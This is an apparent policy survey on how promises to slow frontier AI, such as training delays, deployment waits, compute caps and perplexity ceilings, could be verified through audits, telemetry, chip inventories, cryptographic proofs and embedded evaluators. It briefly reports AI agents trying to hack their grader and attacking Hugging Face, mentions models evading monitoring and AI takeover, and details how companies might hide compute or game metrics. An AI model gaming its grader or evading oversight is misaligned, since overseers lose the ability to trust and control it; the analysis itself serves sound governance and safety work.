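The simplest promise is not to start a training run before a set date. Anthropic made one when it put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Starting the run in December would break that promise. The engineers who operate the chips would know at once, as would an outsider with access to records of what the chips were doing, but rivals and the public would not.

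Outsiders also never saw the original schedule, so some readers suspected that Anthropic gave up nothing by delaying. A better promise would be not to start any training run above a stated size before a stated date. Even then, the company could keep training an older model or use the chips for reinforcement learning.

An honest delay may also achieve little. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. They used their computer model of AI takeoff, which simulates how AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, to compare when a given capability arrives with and without a restriction. Because many of the inputs are uncertain, they report the median of a wide range of results.

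The crucial assumption is that research and development continue during the six weeks. Anthropic's researchers can still run small experiments and find better training methods, and the January run can use whatever they find. The new model comes out later but is better than the one a November run would have produced. Anthropic mainly loses the new model's help with research in the meantime. As a rough illustration, if that help would have made research 6 percent faster, Anthropic loses about two and a half days of progress by going without it for 42 days. If the new model would have doubled the speed of research, the loss would be the full six weeks.

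The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much the next model would speed up research, which outsiders can only guess. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer than estimated. The figure also covers only the postponed run, and Anthropic's transfer of staff to safety and security work might slow the company down more.

In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei called the delay "very substantial", and it is in the race between American developers. But a company can fall well behind its rivals without delaying dangerous AI much, especially if a rival would have built it first anyway. The forecasters' figure, though uncertain, is a better measure of whether the world has gained time for safety work.

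### Waiting before using a new model

Anthropic's other timed promise is to wait 14 days before using any new model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" for capabilities research. The company would break the promise if a researcher asked the model on day three to improve a training algorithm. Only someone who could read the company's internal usage logs would notice.

Several words in the promise would allow progress to continue. Training has no clear end, because a company can keep adding rounds of reinforcement learning to a model that its staff already use. It can also make improvements in small steps, none of which clearly "advances the frontier". And a project aimed at safety can make models more capable as a side effect.

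Amodei wants the law to impose an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. Two groups have estimated the effects of such waits. Lifland and his colleagues looked at AI that could fully automate AI research and at AI that could automate nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) covers artificial superintelligence (ASI), or AI far more capable than any human.

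| Length of wait | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

A waiting period can delay AI by more than its own length because it applies again to each new model. A 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps to it throughout, would therefore delay AI more than a single six-week delay in training. But researchers can go on working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hoped for in September. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because both groups used the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland also generously assumed that the 60-to-90-day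 wait applies to every incremental improvement, so developers could not avoid it by advancing in small steps.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) thinks 14 days is absurdly short. He had compared Amodei's September plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. After the November essay, he decided that slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had suggested a wait of perhaps nine months.

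### Holding back a release

Anyone can see whether a company has released a model, so a promise not to release is the easiest to check. Customers would report a breach within hours. The main doubtful cases are an improved model sold under an old name and a release to selected customers, which Anthropic's pause on *general* release does not rule out.

A promise to limit releases would do little to slow recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the company. A developer that holds back its best model can still use it for research, and keeps the chips that would have run it for customers. But release limits prevent misuse by the public, and may also slow foreign rivals that train models on the outputs of American ones.

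Lifland, Halstead and colleagues favour nearly the opposite approach. Their simplest proposal is a temporary pause in which companies use all of their compute to serve customers, leaving none for making models more capable. This kind of promise limits what researchers can build. It is easy to confuse with a promise to limit what the public can use, because both sound like restraint.

### Capping compute for research

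A cap on research compute would cover a company's whole research effort. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that capabilities research should use no more than 15 percent of a company's compute. In their hypothetical company, it uses 64 percent before the cap. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, or runaway recursive self-improvement, by about a year. That is far longer than the delays estimated for Anthropic's promises, though Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any detail of their proposal.

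A company would break the promise if it used more than 15 percent of its compute for capabilities research. Only insiders could tell, so Larsen and Dean want companies to publish audited figures on how they use their compute.

The obvious way for a company to cheat is to label capabilities research as something else. Larsen and Dean therefore count any compute that makes models even slightly more capable as capabilities research, even when the work also improves safety, but they admit that many cases are hard to classify. Serving customers can also contribute to research if the company trains new models on their conversations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues propose that a company spend at least 70 percent of its compute on customers and perhaps 25 percent on safety research, and that it publish the code and results of its safety research, with few exceptions. Auditors then need not decide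 what counts as safety research, because a company has little reason to disguise valuable capabilities research as safety research if its rivals will read it.

A cap on the percentage of compute used for research also doesn't limit the total. Cutting the share from 64 to 15 percent reduces research compute by a factor of a little over four, but a company that increases its stock of chips by the same factor is back where it started. Better algorithms can also offset the cut, since they get more out of each chip. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might shift compute from research to inference. Leicht notes that limits of this kind are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but also thinks they are fairly easy to game.

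### Perplexity as a ceiling

Another approach is to limit what the models can do. A company would promise not to train any model that scores above an agreed level. An assessor would need access to unreleased models and good tests. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) found that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

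OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which does not depend on a list of tasks that may soon become too easy for models. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln p, which is near zero when p is close to 1 and grows as p falls. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token.

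Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a four-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. Its losses are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 0.92, which average 0.80, so its perplexity is e^0.80, or about 2.2. The model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among about 2.2 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) published the company's own record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued for using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. In Leicht's terms, this combines a ceiling with a safety gate. Altman and Brockman suggested the same yardstick on 30 November.

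OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own code, which it keeps out of their training data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began solving open mathematical problems. In perplexity, that is a fall from 2.69 to 2.14. This seemingly small drop accompanied a very large change in what the models could do.

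### The break in OpenAI's record

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for models since GPT-3.5, one before February 2026 and one after. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year on the first line and about 0.156 a year on the second, or 7.1 times as fast.

The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation for the steep part of the record that does not depend on AI speeding up AI research. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once in a single model. Brockman described the model in similar terms. gw does not claim to have proved this, but thinks it should stand until someone shows that another explanation is better. If gw is right, the steep part of the record is partly catching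 up and may not last.

Indices that score finished models on many tasks show no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation for the disagreement, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. The disagreement matters for a speed limit because, if OpenAI had promised at the start of 2026 to improve no faster than before, it would have broken the promise by its own measure of loss but might have kept it by the indices.

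### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve in return and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The most basic is that loss ignores reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with the scores that Anthropic's internal capability index gives the finished models:

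| OpenAI model | Loss (approximate) | Perplexity | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable of the four models. Better pretraining gave GPT-4.5 a 10-point advantage over GPT-4o, while o3 gained 22 points with almost no change in loss. The effect was smaller among Anthropic's models. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

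Kaplan also objected that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model, for example by changing how it trains the model. Under a ceiling, the company gains by doing badly, which reverses the usual incentive in testing. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns some correct tokens zero probability.

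An auditor would spot that at once, but a company could use a subtler trick, such as changing its tokeniser, the software that divides text into tokens. If the text in the earlier example consisted of two long tokens instead of four, with the same total loss, the average loss per token would double and perplexity would rise from 2.2 to 5. Measuring loss per character would prevent this. To catch other tricks, Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company has hidden.

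The third objection is that if a ceiling stopped companies from improving their pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers possibly more dangerous. The agents in the Hugging Face attack, for example, had tried to hack their grader. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic says that it has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (sets of practice tasks) and that flawed ones helped cause some recent incidents.

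### Whether a flawed ceiling is worth having

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov used models whose weights anyone can download to estimate how much a perplexity ceiling would slow progress if companies could still improve models by other means. Among models with equally good pretraining, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose 52 percent as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. On that basis, a ceiling could at most halve the speed of progress, so a year's worth of progress would take at most about two years. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading companies' models. It also might not hold under an actual ceiling, because every company would then have a strong reason to find improvements outside pretraining.

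Larsen and colleagues worry about that too. They think reinforcement learning could plausibly turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. They also expect an overhang, a stock of progress that companies have made but not yet used. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) relays the same concern from Anthropic, that companies could spend the capped period finding better ways to train models. If the cap was later lifted or someone broke it, capabilities could jump most of the way to where they would have been without it.

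Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a ceiling, because even a temporary one buys time and the industry could improve a flawed standard once it existed. This seems right, provided an outsider does the measuring. At present each company uses its own code, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable, and a single ceiling for all of them would be meaningless. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset, but neither of OpenAI's proposals names anyone to do it.

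Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's perplexity figures give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. An assessor could reveal less by reporting only whether a model is above or below the ceiling. Perplexity also reflects gains in efficiency, which a cap on compute misses. The commentator Tenobrus, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), preferred it to compute for this reason.

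### Limiting AI's own share of research

Kaplan would track three things besides loss: the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The third is the closest to what Amodei fears, and a company could promise to keep it below some limit. But Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI helps companies with routine jobs such as writing code to filter training data, as it has for years. At the other, an AI would build its successor with no human intervention or understanding. A company making this promise would have to set its limit somewhere between the two.

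Developers could promise to cap the share of research work that AI does. That share would have to be measured carefully, because when it is high, a small increase speeds up research a lot. Suppose AI does a fraction f of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. Research then goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast as it would without AI. It goes twice as fast at 50 percent, ten times as fast at 90 percent and twenty times as fast at 95 percent, so an auditor who mistook 95 percent for 90 would miss a doubling of speed.

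The share also depends on whether one counts lines of code, hours of human work saved or decisions about what to try next. A company could nominally keep to the cap by having a person approve each step an AI proposes, even if nobody had time to understand the steps. To catch this, an evaluator would have to read the agents' work records and talk to the researchers who were supposed to be in charge.

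## Checking how computing power is used

Compute is easier to check than AI's share of research, because an outsider can start by counting chips. A few manufacturers make nearly all advanced AI chips, each costs tens of thousands of dollars, and a large group of them needs as much electricity as a town. The United Nations (2025), in a brief on verifying frontier AI, adds that compute comes in measurable units and that only a few companies have enough of it.

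A chip count also limits what a company can have done. The size of a training run, in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), is

FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

where utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 of them perform about 3 × 10²⁶ in 90 days, and even at full utilisation they could not exceed 8 × 10²⁶. An inspector who trusts the chip count therefore knows the largest run that was possible without seeing any code.

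Establishing what the chips did is harder. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides the work into two checks. Auditors have to confirm that the company uses the compute they can see as it claims, and that it has no compute they cannot see. Lifland argues that almost every promise to slow down needs both checks, even if it doesn't mention compute. A company that has promised to delay a training run, or to wait before using a new model for research, can break that promise by using chips that nobody monitors.

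### Counting the chips

An inventory lists how many chips of each type a company controls and where they are. It starts from chipmakers' sales records, shipping data, the company's purchase accounts and visits to its data centres. The parties first have to agree which types of chip to count. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of methods for enforcing international agreements, covers specialised AI chips and leaves open whether someone could break an agreement using consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors.

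A company could cheat by keeping chips at an undeclared site, but this is difficult on a large scale. If each chip uses 1.2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling, 100,000 chips need 120 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. The electricity supplier would notice, and the buildings and cooling equipment would be visible from space. But 1,000 chips need only 1.2 megawatts, which is unremarkable for an industrial building, and a company could link many such sites over the internet.

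The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI development, considers this tactic in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*. The operator could disguise the traffic between sites with encrypted connections and misleading data. But inspecting one site might expose its links to the others and so reveal the whole network. MIRI thinks such an operation would be highly unlikely to stay secret.

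A company could cheat more simply by having a subsidiary rent chips from a foreign cloud provider. Neither the company's purchase records nor its electricity bills would include these chips. To detect them, auditors would need the provider's customer records or the company's payment records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists "know your customer" rules among the possible remedies. These would require providers to identify whoever rents their chips, as banks identify account holders.

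### Telling training from other work

Companies already run software that assigns jobs to chips, and its logs can show how many chip-hours each job used. Because the company produces those logs itself, an auditor wants a second source that is harder to edit. One option is telemetry, the routine measurements that data centres collect on how their machines are running.

Training and inference leave different patterns in power use, network traffic, memory traffic and processor activity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers trained on such data identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. The operators in those tests were cooperative, and nobody had systematically tested whether the classifiers still worked when an operator disguised training. Accuracy fell when an operator spread training over several providers.

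Even a classifier that is right 95 percent of the time would raise many false alarms across thousands of jobs. Suppose 200 of 10,000 jobs are hidden training, and the classifier is equally accurate on hidden training and honest jobs. It would catch 190 of the 200 but also flag 490 honest jobs, so 72 percent of its alarms would be false. An alarm is therefore a good reason to look at a job's code, but not to accuse anyone of cheating. Since false alarms can destroy an agreement between honest companies, the auditor needs a second step before telling rivals anything.

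Researchers have begun to study deliberate evasion. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tests a classifier against operators who try to deceive it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) analyses the electric current that Nvidia H200 chips draw, using recordings in which training is hidden inside work declared as serving customers. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) also relies on physical signals. A company cannot rewrite a reading from someone else's sensor, but it could still change the work itself, for example by adding pauses or pointless calculations.

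A developer might also split one large training run into many jobs, each too small to attract attention. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call this compute structuring, by analogy with splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting rules. They think cloud providers could probably detect it, but their method depends on first correctly classifying what each machine is doing.

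A physical signal can at best identify the type of calculation, but a cap on capabilities research depends on what the calculation is for. Reinforcement learning, for instance, consists largely of inference but makes a model more capable, while a safety team may train a small model to catch misuse. An auditor who treated all training as forbidden and all inference as allowed would misjudge both cases.

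### Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures

The most detailed plan for checking the purpose of compute as well as its quantity is Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures (VCAD), which the AI Futures Project published in November 2026. Companies would regularly report how they divide their compute among different uses, and an outside auditor would check the reports. VCAD remains a proposal. Larsen and Dean describe four steps.

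The company logs every job in a database, with the chip-hours used, the type of chip and the time. The four types of job are research and development, inference for customers, inference for the company's own staff, and monitoring. A research entry includes the job's owner, code and datasets. An inference entry includes the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the text is later used in training.

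Research entries also identify any AI agent that started the job, and any jobs and agents that the job started in turn. This matters because a single agent can launch many experiments. The database includes transcripts except for customers with zero-data-retention contracts, which forbid the company from storing their text. These accounts are an obvious place to hide research, because the auditor could see how much compute they used but not read the conversations.

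The company measures the computing power of its different chips in a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI classifiers and human reviewers then decide which jobs count as capabilities research. Larsen and Dean's definition covers experiments on algorithms and data, the generation and filtering of training data, training, and any internal inference that supports these activities. The company also estimates how much compute was idle because machines had broken down, were kept as spares, or were new and not yet in use.

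The choice of conversion ratio can change the result a lot. For example, a company might do research on 10,000 new chips and serve customers on 60,000 old ones. If a new chip counts as three old ones, research takes 33 percent of the company's compute. If it counts as two, research takes 25 percent.

**Disclosure.** Larsen and Dean suggest a public report every two weeks. Their hypothetical company shifts its compute as follows:

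| Use of compute | Before the slowdown | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results later used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with minimal effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean count customer work that feeds into training as part of the capabilities total. With that work included, the total falls from 66 to 20 percent. They recommend a stricter cap of 15 percent.

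Each report would also explain the method, give the conversion ratios and the estimated error, and list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would describe perhaps 30 projects that the company says do not advance capabilities, chosen at random, with a higher chance of selection for projects that use more compute. Outside researchers could then judge whether the company labelled them fairly.

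The auditor has to confirm the allocation, look for missing compute and estimate how wrong the report could be. Larsen and Dean admit that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under heavy pressure to cheat. With additional auditing, they think the error could be kept to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the company's compute, a company that reports 15 percent might be using 21 percent. That would be a serious breach, but still less than a third of the 64 percent it used before.

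Larsen and Dean want penalties for false reports. They would begin with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish, and later move to financial filings or a dedicated regulation. Executives might still lie, and staff might conspire without their leaders' knowledge. But a chief executive who is liable for a figure has a strong reason to have it checked internally before reporting it, which may be one of the plan's more useful effects.

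Larsen and Dean expect a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 to delay the explosion by one year. The length of the delay depends on how much research slows when it loses compute, which is uncertain. If, for illustration, research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, cutting research's share of compute from 64 to 15 percent slows it by a factor of about 2.1. An explosion that was a year away would then be a little over two years away, a delay close to their estimate. If it was only three months away, the same cap would delay it by little more than three months. The delay therefore shrinks the longer companies wait to begin. Larsen and Dean think even a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a more durable policy.

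### A reconciliation with invented numbers

Auditors can compare the logs with records that other people keep. Suppose a company owns 110,000 identical chips and has promised to use at most 15 percent of its compute for capabilities research. There are 336 hours in two weeks, so its chips supply 36.96 million chip-hours. The company's logs divide them like this:

| Logged use (invented figures) | Million chip-hours | Share |
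|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 20.00 | 54.1% |
| Misuse classifiers | 4.00 | 10.8% |
| Capabilities research | 5.50 | 14.9% |
| Other research | 4.00 | 10.8% |
| Idle | 3.46 | 9.4% |

The total matches the chip count, and the company is just below its cap. The auditor then reads the electricity meters. If a working chip uses 1.2 kilowatts and an idle one 0.3, the logged 33.5 million working chip-hours and 3.46 million idle chip-hours should have used 41.2 gigawatt-hours. The meters show 43.4. Each chip-hour that the company used but logged as idle adds 0.9 kilowatt-hours, so the difference of 2.2 gigawatt-hours corresponds to about 2.4 million chip-hours of undeclared work.

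The auditor also finds payments to a foreign cloud provider, whose invoices cover 10,000 chips for the whole two weeks. That adds 3.36 million chip-hours, none of which appear in the logs. If all the undeclared work was capabilities research, such research used 11.26 million of 40.32 million chip-hours, or 28 percent, nearly twice the cap.

The invoices are much better evidence than the meter reading. If the company used the rented chips for research, the invoices are enough by themselves to put it at 22 percent. The meter reading justifies little more than further questions, because a 5 percent error in one assumption would explain most of the difference. If working chips really use 1.26 kilowatts instead of 1.2, an honest company's meters would read 43.2 gigawatt-hours.

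Comparing totals would not expose research that the company had logged as something else, but the random sample of 30 projects could. If a tenth of the compute labelled as harmless went to capabilities research, the chance that at least one mislabelled project appears in the sample is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96 percent. If only a fiftieth was mislabelled, the chance is 45 percent for one report but 97 percent over six reports, which take three months. These figures assume that someone would recognise a mislabelled project from its description, but a company would naturally choose to mislabel projects whose purpose is debatable.

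### Ways around an accurate count

Lifland points out that a company subject to a cap on research compute might use another company's publicly available model to automate its own research. The seller would report that compute as serving customers, and the buyer would not report it because the work did not run on its chips. Both companies could truthfully report that they were below the cap, so auditors would have to ask what large customers do with the models they rent.

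Some of these gaps appear in SB 27, a bill that a California state senator introduced in December 2026. It would cap research compute at the largest developers from April 2027 and make them wait before using new models for research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill but worry that both rules cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Better methods already make small new models competitive with larger old ones, so a company could do its research with models below that threshold. It could also leave research to start-ups outside the cap, then acquire the results. The bill lets each developer choose how to measure its compute, and independent checks would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

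A company can also offset a cap honestly, with better algorithms. There is some dispute about how much researchers could improve algorithms with little compute for experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses improvements that help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a new model design makes a run of 10²⁰ FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient, but a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. A company limited to small experiments could easily overlook such a design. Davidson nevertheless expects these effects to be only a small obstacle to an intelligence explosion, based on his guess about how companies measure their progress. He wants companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

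Unlike a delay to a single training run, a cap on research compute at least slows the search for better algorithms. Lifland also warns that discoveries waiting for a postponed run could leak to other developers or be stolen. The preferred policy in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) combines a cap, for its immediate effect, with a rule that only older models may do AI research, for its later effect. Auditors would then have to check which model each research agent was using as well as how many chips it had.

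### Proving what the chips computed

Logs and meters cannot show for certain what a particular computing job did. Technical verification is meant to let an inspector confirm the calculation itself, preferably without learning the company's secrets.

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) is an early and influential proposal for checking training runs. Software built into each chip would occasionally record a trace of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a full record of each training run, including the data, the code and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips and ask the developer to identify the training run that produced the recorded weights. They could then repeat short stretches of that run to check whether one intermediate version leads to the next. Shavit also wanted governments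 to track chip sales, so that nobody could train on chips outside the system.

Sampling makes these checks practical. If a forbidden run uses 1 percent of a company's chips, an inspection of 300 randomly chosen chips has a 95 percent chance of including at least one chip used in that run. Repeating 1 percent of the training steps takes roughly 1 percent extra compute. However, chips may add numbers in a different order when they repeat a calculation, which changes the rounding. Inspectors have to allow for these small differences, and a dishonest developer could try to hide a forbidden run within them.

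Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on 18 expert interviews to design a broader system for agreements between states. It covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months and has six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others:

- security features inside the chips, which log their activity;
- network taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips;
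- sensors that measure power use and similar signals, combined with partial repetition of the declared work;
- protected channels for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- the work of national intelligence agencies.

Separate layers help because a cheat has to defeat all of them. Three independent layers that each catch half of all cheats would together catch seven out of eight. Baker and colleagues found that the layers based on people need little preparation, though how well they work depends on how many accomplices a cheat has and how loyal they are. The chip features offer the closest view of what a chip is doing, but a government would have to trust the supplier, and insecure chips might need replacing. Engineers could add some taps and sensors to existing data centres. Baker and colleagues expect that, without substantial further research, a determined state could get around all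 three technical layers.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) contains a schematic design for a gateway device that records all the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips. Such a system can rely on cryptographic fingerprints, short codes that change if anyone alters the underlying data. The company keeps the data and the inspector keeps the fingerprints, so if the inspector later asks to see the data from a particular hour, the company cannot substitute a more innocent version.

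Cryptographic proofs could go further by showing which model answered a question. *Sable* (2026) explains that someone who sends a question to an online model gets back only text and cannot tell which model wrote it. In a proof of inference, the company first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights. With each answer, it supplies mathematical evidence that those weights produced the answer from the question asked. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights.

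Checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a company claims that A × B = C. A checker can test this without repeating the multiplication by picking a random list of zeros and ones, r, and seeing whether A × (B × r) equals C × r. A wrong C passes this test at most half the time, so its chance of passing twenty independent tests is less than one in a million. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, one test takes about 3 × 10⁸ multiplications, while computing C by the ordinary method takes 10¹². Modern proof systems use more elaborate versions of this idea.

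The difficulty is that producing a proof takes the company a lot of computing time. According to *Sable*, earlier systems took up to 15 minutes per inference for models with as many as 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Commercial models answer in seconds and can be far larger. *NanoZK* (2026) makes the proofs smaller by proving each layer of a model separately, and those for a 12-layer model total about 83 kilobytes. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) is aimed at commercial services and proves only a random sample of the matrix multiplications. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies zero-knowledge proofs to training.

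| Method | Stage | Main overhead | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAD | Proposed | Logging and auditors' time | Job records, code and datasets; the public sees totals and sample projects |
| Telemetry and current sensors | Tested in research; not ready to verify an agreement | None for existing telemetry; new sensors otherwise | The probable type of work |
| Shavit's training checks | Proposed | Recording weights and repeating some training | Whether the recorded weights match a declared run |
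| Gateway device | Schematic design | Extra network equipment | Fingerprints, then selected data on request |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Research systems | Up to 15 minutes per inference in earlier systems | That a particular model produced an output, without its weights |

In verifying a promise to slow down, a proof of inference would be most useful for checking the chips that a company says are serving customers. It could confirm that they are running the released model instead of training its successor. But a valid proof doesn't show who submitted the queries, so a company could use its released model to write training data and still prove every answer. A proof also can't account for chips that the company never declared, so even with perfect cryptography, those would have to be counted another way.

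### Companies and states

The amount of this technology an agreement needs depends on whom it binds. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, concludes that the technical tools are not ready for use in a treaty. A treaty to pause training today would probably require countries to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites, and better tools would later allow the data centres to reopen. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues instead that inspectors with access to digital records, staff and buildings could make unapproved training extremely difficult to hide, without new technology. This approach depends heavily on whether a suspicious government would admit such inspectors and let them see enough.

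That obstacle is smaller within one country. A government can order a company to open its records and compare them with the records of chip suppliers, power companies and cloud providers subject to the same law. It can also protect employees who report a breach. Lifland and colleagues thought in August that the US government could, with almost no preparation, require American companies to slow down, although preparation would make the policy cheaper and more effective.

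A state that wanted to cheat could order a power company to falsify its figures, hide a data centre on a military base or imprison a whistleblower. A state might also suspect that foreign monitoring devices were there to steal its models. Baker and colleagues therefore want both sides to examine the equipment before anyone installs it.

An American company's domestic rivals might accept an audit backed by American courts, but the Chinese government would have little reason to. Adopting VCAD first would give American companies practice in logging and classifying their work, but an agreement with China would still need evidence that does not depend on trusting American auditors.

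## Placing independent evaluators inside companies

An evaluator working inside an AI company can learn things that usage records don't show. An electricity bill might show that 50,000 chips were busy in December, and the work might be labelled safety research in a job log. The evaluator can ask the researchers what the work was for, read the plan they wrote beforehand and try out the resulting model. The evaluator may also hear over lunch that a run planned for February has moved up to December, or that half the team doesn't believe the official account.

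Internal documents can also differ from public ones. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which METR read and in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement may have been accurate, but readers couldn't tell from it how close to two the company thought the figure was.

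In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### What Anthropic offered METR

In September, Anthropic promised to embed evaluators, and on 15 October it announced the first team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly matching what Anthropic's own risk assessors use. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment. It also named two other evaluators, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and said it was in early talks with several more, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's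 agents had attacked in July.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Placing evaluators inside a company does not help much if they cannot tell an ordinary experiment from a forbidden one.

Under the October terms, METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories the two defined in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and details of model architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, without revealing the redacted information.

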